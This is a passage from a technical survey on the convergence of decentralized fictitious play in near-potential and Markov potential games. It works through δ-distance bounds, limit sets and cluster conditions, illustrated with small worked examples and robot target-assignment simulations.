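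However, the convergence theorem does not cover this simulation. Eksin and Ribeiro state that the game has a potential when all the robots start from the same place, but in the simulation they start from different places. Let hᵢ(k) be robot i's payoff for being alone at target k. Suppose robots i and j are both at k, and the other three robots are each at a different target, leaving l empty. Robot i moves to l and gains hᵢ(l). Robot j follows and loses hⱼ(k). Robot i returns to k and gains hᵢ(k), and robot j follows again and loses hⱼ(l). Both robots are back where they started, so these changes would add up to zero if the game had an exact potential. For one pair of robots and one pair of targets in the simulation, they add up to 0.34.

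### Measuring the distance to a potential game

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, measure how far a game is from having a potential. They compare two games by how much an agent's gain from switching alone can differ between them, and call the largest such difference the maximum pairwise difference. If the second game has an exact potential Φ, this is

δ = max | [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(l, a₋ᵢ)] − [Φ(k, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(l, a₋ᵢ)] |

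where the maximum is over all agents i, all pairs of actions k and l, and all actions of the others. The measure uses gains instead of payoffs because a bonus that an agent receives whatever it does has no effect on its choices.

One of their examples is this game, which lists the row agent's payoff first:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 8, 2 | 8, 8 |
| Row B | 2, 2 | 12, 10 |

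Starting from (A, A), the column agent gains 6 by switching to B, and the row agent then gains 4 by also switching to B. The column agent loses 8 by switching back to A, and the row agent then gains 6 by switching back too. These four changes add up to 8, but in a potential game they would add up to 0. So in any potential game, at least one of the four must differ by 2 or more from its value here. Candogan and colleagues give a potential game in which no gain differs by more than 2, so δ = 2.

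For larger games, convex optimisation can find the closest potential game because the potential equations are linear. For the five robots, the sum of 0.34 over four moves means δ is at least 0.085. It is at most about 0.175, the distance to a game where all robots get the same payoff for a given target, halfway between their highest and lowest actual payoffs for that target.

Fictitious play can fail to converge in a game arbitrarily close to one where it converges. Candogan and colleagues describe a game with three actions per agent in which it converges from every pure start under a particular tie-breaking rule. Lowering the payoffs for matching actions by any small amount makes the action frequencies cycle, much as in Shapley's game. But the original game is not close to a potential game. Its gains along one cycle of six moves add up to 3, so δ is at least 1/2.

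### How Φ rises in a near-potential game

In *Decentralized Fictitious Play in Near-Potential Games with Time-Varying Communication Networks*, Aydın and colleagues extend the analysis to agents who share histograms over a changing network. As in the exact case, the first-order change in Φ is 1/(t+1) times the sum over agents of

Φ(aᵢ(t+1), f₋ᵢ(t)) − Φ(f(t))

With an exact potential, each of these terms equals the agent's gain in payoff. Now it can fall short of that gain by up to δ, and the N agents together can fall short by up to Nδ. (The bound on δ holds for single actions, so it also holds when we average over the frequencies.) With β(t) for the equilibrium gap, measured in the agents' actual payoffs, and ℓ(t) for their total loss from wrong estimates,

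Φ(f(t+1)) − Φ(f(t)) ≥ [β(t) − ℓ(t) − Nδ]/(t+1) − C/(t+1)²

If f(t) is not an ε-equilibrium, some agent can gain more than ε, so β(t) > ε. The tracking error is O(log t / t), so ℓ(t) is too. This gives the inequality of Aydın and colleagues:

Φ(f(t+1)) − Φ(f(t)) ≥ (ε − Nδ)/(t+1) − O(log t / t²)

With the sharper tracking bound of O(1/t), the last term becomes O(1/t²), the same order as when every agent observes everything. In either case, once t is large, Φ rises whenever some agent could gain noticeably more than Nδ, but may fall otherwise.

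Summing the first inequality over time also bounds the gap β(t). The losses and second-order errors have finite sums, but Nδ/(t+1) does not, so the bound on the sum of β(t)/(t+1) up to time T grows like Nδ · ln T. Dividing by the sum of the weights 1/(t+1) shows that the weighted average of β(t) is at most Nδ in the limit. This holds for any δ, but the gap can still be large from time to time.

### Why the limit set is defined by values of Φ

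Aydın and colleagues prove that the frequencies converge to the set of profiles x with

Φ(x) ≥ the lowest value of Φ at any Nδ-equilibrium

The frequencies must keep coming back close to the Nδ-equilibria. If they stayed away forever, Φ would rise by at least a fixed multiple of 1/(t+1) in every late round and eventually exceed its maximum. Whenever the frequencies leave again, Φ is at least about as high as its lowest value at the Nδ-equilibria, and it rises until they return.

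The argument constrains the frequencies only through Φ, so between visits to the Nδ-equilibria they may go anywhere as long as Φ rises. Among the Nδ-equilibria, Φ can also fall, which would let play leave and Φ rise again. For exact potential games, step 5 rules this out because infinitely many such excursions would raise Φ too far, but here Φ may lose as much between excursions as it gains during them.

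The set can be very large, even for δ = 0. In the three-agent example, Φ is lowest among the equilibria at the mixed one, where it is 2. If all three agents have the same frequency x of A, then

Φ = 2 + (3x − 1)²

which is never below 2. So the set contains every profile in which the three frequencies are equal, although only three of these are equilibria. Aydın and colleagues write that their result implies convergence to a Nash equilibrium when δ = 0. That follows only if the equilibrium is unique, as Candogan and colleagues point out for their version of the theorem. With several equilibria, convergence in exact potential games depends on the earlier proofs.

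### Ending up near a single equilibrium

This limit set leaves open whether play might keep moving between the neighbourhoods of several equilibria. Aydın, Arefizadeh and Eksin (2021), in *Decentralized Fictitious Play Converges Near a Nash Equilibrium in Near-Potential Games*, show that it does not if two further conditions hold:

1. The game has finitely many equilibria.
2. For some α > 2Nδ, every α-equilibrium is closer to some equilibrium than a quarter of the smallest distance between any two equilibria.

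The second condition implies that the approximate equilibria form separate clusters, one around each equilibrium. The frequencies must cross a gap of at least a fixed width to get from one cluster to another. In each round of a crossing, they move by at most a constant multiple of 1/(t+1), and Φ rises by at least another constant multiple of 1/(t+1). The crossing therefore raises Φ by at least a fixed amount, however late it happens. If δ is small enough, Φ varies by less than this amount within each cluster. Every crossing then leads to an equilibrium with a higher Φ, so only finitely many crossings can occur.

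Suppose, for example, that the three agents value a match on A at 2.005, 2 and 1.995 instead of 2 each. If both of the others play A, agent 1 gains 4.01 by switching from B to A, while Φ rises by 4. No agent's gain from switching differs from the change in Φ by more than 0.01, so δ = 0.01 and Nδ = 0.03. At every 0.03-equilibrium, the frequencies of A are all above 0.99, all below 0.02 or all within 0.05 of 1/3. These equilibria form three separate clusters, and the second condition holds with α = 0.1.

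If the values are 2.1, 2 and 1.9, the same calculation gives δ = 0.2 and Nδ = 0.6. When all three frequencies are equal and below 1/3, no agent can gain more than about 0.17. All these profiles are therefore 0.6-equilibria, so the clusters around all-B and the mixed equilibrium merge and the theorem no longer applies, although play may still converge.

The proof needs a much smaller δ than the second condition suggests, because it also requires the rise in Φ during a crossing to exceed the variation in Φ within a cluster. With the paper's constants, δ would have to be below 0.0001 in the three-agent example. Comparing the values of Φ directly allows a larger δ. At the 0.03-equilibria, Φ is at least 5.9 near all-A, between 2.9 and 3.1 near all-B, and close to 2 near the mixed equilibrium. Φ rises outside the clusters, so late play can only move to a cluster with a higher value. It therefore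 settles near one equilibrium even for δ = 0.01.

### Simulations with different beliefs

Near-potential games arise when agents stop learning before their beliefs agree. Each agent then best-responds as if its own belief were correct, so even agents with a common objective act on slightly different payoffs. If every belief is within v of some common belief, δ is at most Rv.

Aydın and colleagues simulated this case in both papers. Agents receive noisy signals about the targets' positions for 10 rounds and then keep their estimates for the rest of the run. As in Eksin and Ribeiro's simulation, an agent gets a payoff only if it is alone at its target, and the payoff is larger for nearer targets.

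| | Earlier paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and targets | 5 | 10 |
| Networks | ring, star | ring, star |
| Runs per network | 20 | 20 |
| Rounds per run | 50 | 500 |
| Runs ending with one agent at each target | all | all |

In the ten-agent simulations by Aydın and colleagues, the frequencies approached equilibrium faster on the star than on the ring. Swenson and colleagues found the opposite order in their five-vehicle simulations, where the vehicles averaged loads instead of sharing histograms.

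These simulations are a weak test of how much misalignment fictitious play can tolerate. Neither paper reports δ, and every one-to-one assignment is an equilibrium whatever the agents believe about the distances, although their disagreements can affect which assignment they reach. A harder test would use a game whose equilibria change with the agents' beliefs.

### Estimation errors that never vanish

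A permanent error in the estimates has much the same effect as a misfit in the payoffs. If the tracking errors eventually stay below some η > 0, each agent's loss is at most 2Kη, and the lower bound on the rise in Φ becomes

[ε − N(δ + 2Kη)]/(t+1) − O(1/t²)

So 2Kη simply adds to δ, and the limit set is the same as before with N(δ + 2Kη) in place of Nδ.

For instance, suppose the three agents round every frequency they report to the nearest hundredth. Each estimate can then be off by up to 0.005, and the sum s of the other two agents' frequencies by up to 0.01. A is better than B by 3s − 2, so an agent can misjudge this difference by up to 0.03 and lose at most that much. Rounding therefore has the same effect on the bound as δ = 0.03, which is three times the misfit in the example with match values of 2.005, 2 and 1.995.

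Such errors can keep the frequencies moving forever, even with an exact potential. This happens in the matching game when the two agents communicate only each time the number of rounds has grown by 1%. Each agent's estimate is then off by at most 0.01 and its loss is at most 0.02, so the bound allows for 0.04-equilibria, but neither agent can ever gain more than about 0.0025 by deviating. The bound is loose here because it assumes that both agents lose as much as possible in every round.

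### Markov potential games

In a Markov game, the agents' actions affect both their current payoffs and the state, which determines the game they play next. A policy specifies how an agent acts in each state, and its value is the agent's expected total payoff, with later payoffs discounted. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a Markov potential game as one in which some function of the starting state and everyone's policies changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy.

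A stochastic game may not be a potential game even if the game in each state is one. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 only in state X and agent 2 gets 1 only in state Y, regardless of their actions there. The game in each state then has a constant potential. But if matching actions lead to X and different actions lead to Y, agent 1 wants to match and agent 2 wants to differ, as in matching pennies. One sufficient condition for a potential game is that the game in each state has a potential and the agents' actions do not affect the transitions between states.

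Most of the convergence results for fictitious play in such games assume identical payoffs. In *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021), agents track action frequencies separately for each state and estimate each state's value. They best-respond to the frequencies for the current state and the estimated values of the states that may follow. If the game is ergodic, so that agents keep returning to every state, play converges to equilibria in which strategies depend only on the current state. Without ergodicity, the proof requires updating the frequencies for all states at once, which is possible in a computation but not in actual play.

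*Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (2022) proves convergence for another version with identical payoffs, where only one agent controls the transitions. *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* covers agents who must also learn the game. These agents estimate payoffs and transition probabilities by averaging what happened after each combination of state and joint action, so they need to observe everyone's actions.

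A more recent result allows the agents' payoffs to differ. In *Fictitious Play in Product Markov Games With Kullback-Leibler Control Cost*, Nakhleh, Aydin and colleagues (2025) study agents who each control the transitions of their own local state and are penalized for the effort. The agents update their beliefs about one another's policies from the states they observe. Nakhleh and colleagues prove that play converges to a Nash equilibrium and illustrate this with agents who must find short paths across a grid without colliding. According to *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), the result applies to the games in this class that have a Markov potential.

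These agents learn from states or actions they observe, not from estimates relayed by neighbours. Histogram sharing would be harder in this setting because an agent's record for a state changes only when play visits that state. Agents can also learn without tracking others. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) reports that independent policy-gradient methods, in which each agent gradually adjusts its own policy, converge at a polynomial rate in Markov potential games.

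Near-potential games have a Markov counterpart, the Markov α-potential game, in which the change in an agent's value may differ from the change in the potential by up to α. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning* describes a 2024 best-response method by Das and Eksin that reaches an approximate equilibrium in finite time in such games with shared constraints. It also describes a 2026 policy-gradient method by Etesami that limits, with high probability, how far play falls short of equilibrium while the agents are still learning.
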